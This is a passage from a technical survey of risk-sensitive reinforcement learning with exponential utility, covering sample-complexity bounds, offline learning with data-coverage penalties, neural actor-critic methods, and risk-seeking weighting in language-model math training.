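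32SAγ² Φ(x) log(2SA/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²).

The algorithm is the same, so it needs as much data as before. The bound is better because the new proof uses the variance of the exponentials, while the earlier proof used only their range. The next table gives both bounds for 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The values lie between 0 and 10.

| β | x | 2025 bound | October 2026 bound |
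|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0 | 42 million | 670 million |
| −0.1 | 1 | 120 million | 730 million |
| −0.5 | 5 | 36 billion | 3.9 billion |
| −1 | 10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| −2 | 20 | 2.5 × 10²² | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The 2025 bound is exp(|β|/(1 − γ))/16 times the new one, so the new bound is better only when risk aversion is strong enough that |β|/(1 − γ) exceeds about 2.8.

Some exponential growth in the number of samples is unavoidable here too. Mortensen and Talebi prove a lower bound proportional to SAγ² exp(x)/(ε²β²). In their hard problem, every action leads to a state that gives a reward of either 1 or 0 at every step forever, and the agent must distinguish two nearly equal probabilities of reaching the good state. Their lower bound gives no information when |β| is below about 1.1(1 − γ). Bahrami and colleagues later pointed out that the same proof gives Φ(x) in place of exp(x),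 which covers small β as well. The upper and lower bounds for learning Q now differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 at γ = 0.9, apart from constants and logarithms. The bounds for learning a policy differ by more.

A worst-case bound can be far from the number of samples a typical problem requires. Mortensen and Talebi tested their algorithm on a river with eight states, where swimming left earns a small reward easily and swimming right earns a large one with difficulty. With γ = 0.95, they used β = 0, −1 and −1.25 in the convention used here, and datasets of 160 to 1,600 samples. In averages over 1,000 runs, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy rose with risk aversion, sharply so between −1 and −1.25. At β = −1, x is 20 and exp(x) is about 485 million, but the experiment showed clear learning with at most 1,600 samples.

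For the discounted static value, the exponential factor shrinks with the risk parameter. The parameter at step t is βγ^{t+1}, so the relative variance of the next state's exponential value is at most Φ(|β|γ^{t+1}/(1 − γ))/4. With β = −1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 2,025 at the first step, 5.3 after 10 steps and 0.33 after 20. For the fixed-risk recursion, it is about 5,500 at every step. A rare disaster that can happen only late therefore takes many samples to learn about under the recursion but few under the static definition, which gives it little weight. A disaster that can happen at the start takes many samples under both. Once the agent has estimated the transition probabilities, it can compute a static policy with the backward pass of Hau and colleagues.

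### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the agent learns from a dataset that some other policy collected and can't try actions itself. This setting is natural in medicine, where exploration is dangerous, and it is also where a disaster missing from the data does the most harm. In their offline paper of November 2026, Bahrami and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from the data and subtract a penalty from each action's reward, with larger penalties for actions that appear less often in the data. They then solve the fixed-risk recursion with the reduced rewards.

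The penalty also applies to risk-seeking agents, which like gambles with known odds but should still avoid actions whose odds they don't know.

Up to constants and logarithms, a dataset of this size is enough for small ε:

S C Φ(x) / (d_min (1 − γ)²β²ε²).

C measures how badly the data cover the actions of the optimal policy, and d_min is the smallest share of discounted time that this policy spends in any state. The lower bound has the same factor S C Φ(x)/(β²ε²), with a single 1/(1 − γ) and without d_min, so an exponential number of samples is again unavoidable in the worst case.

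The upper bound's dependence on d_min is a serious weakness for cautious agents. If the optimal policy never enters some dangerous state, d_min is 0 and the bound is infinite. Avoiding such states is often the purpose of risk aversion. Bahrami and colleagues note this requirement that the optimal policy reach every state and would like to remove it.

The penalty shows how much data the method needs. It is at most 1/(1 − γ), the whole range of possible values, and an action with the maximum penalty looks worthless. With a million samples, 80 state-action pairs, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the penalty for a pair falls below the maximum after about 1,100 samples when β is close to zero, 11,500 at β = −0.5 and 650,000 at β = −1. The average pair has only 12,500 samples, so at β = −1 the data have almost no influence on the policy.

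### Neural networks

Problems with many states need neural networks in place of tables. A network has difficulty representing exponential values that range over many orders of magnitude, so researchers try to avoid them in deep methods. They have mostly built actor-critic methods, in which one network, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, chooses actions.

Granados and Pacheco's method, rsEAC, counts randomness in the agent's actions as risk and never explicitly stores the exponential values or their gradients. They tested it on robot-control tasks with added risks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its updates were numerically more stable than those of earlier methods, and it learned risk-sensitive behaviour on tasks where those methods had struggled.

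Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco's variational method averages over actions instead and uses the adversary formula. For a fixed distortion Q of the probabilities, the formula contains only an ordinary average under Q and a relative entropy, so samples from Q give unbiased estimates. The method trains networks to generate next states and rewards from Q. They tested it on small tabular problems and on risky MuJoCo tasks, and found that changing β changed the policy's attitude to risk as intended.

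An imperfect distortion makes the value too high for negative β and too low for positive β, so an undertrained adversary makes the agent closer to risk-neutral. Taking the logarithm of a small-sample average also does this. Jonnalagadda and colleagues optimise a bound that comes from the same formula.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply exponential utility to language models in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. A model receives a mathematics problem, writes an answer, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. All the randomness comes from the model's choice of words, so the usual recursion would give the plain mean at every β.

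For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the static value is

(1/β) log(1 − p + p exp(β)).

They use a positive β, which makes training more sensitive to problems the model rarely solves. At β = 2, raising p by a small amount increases the objective by 3.2 times that amount when p is near 0, and by only 0.43 times when p is near 1. Under the mean, both factors are 1. In training, the model writes several answers to each problem, and an answer with reward r gets the weight

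(1/β) [ exp(βr) / (average of exp(βr) over the answers) − 1 ].

Risk-seeking training can give more weight to a rare correct answer only if one appears among the samples. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes eight answers, all eight are wrong with probability 0.92. Every weight is then zero, whatever the value of β, so the weights have no effect.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with five language models on six sets of mathematics problems. It raised the chance that at least one of several answers was correct, and maintained or improved the accuracy of single answers. These experiments measure the effect on exploration, and accuracy is still a mean, so a positive β is used here to aid training.

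| Method | Value it optimises | Random actions | How it handles the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granados and Pacheco | static value, if undiscounted | count as risk | avoids storing exponential values |
| Granados and colleagues | usual recursion | plain average | samples from a learned, distorted model |
| Jonnalagadda and colleagues | fixed-risk recursion, discount outside | count only through the next state | optimises a bound |
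| Jiang and colleagues | static value for each problem | the only source of risk | compares answers to the same problem |
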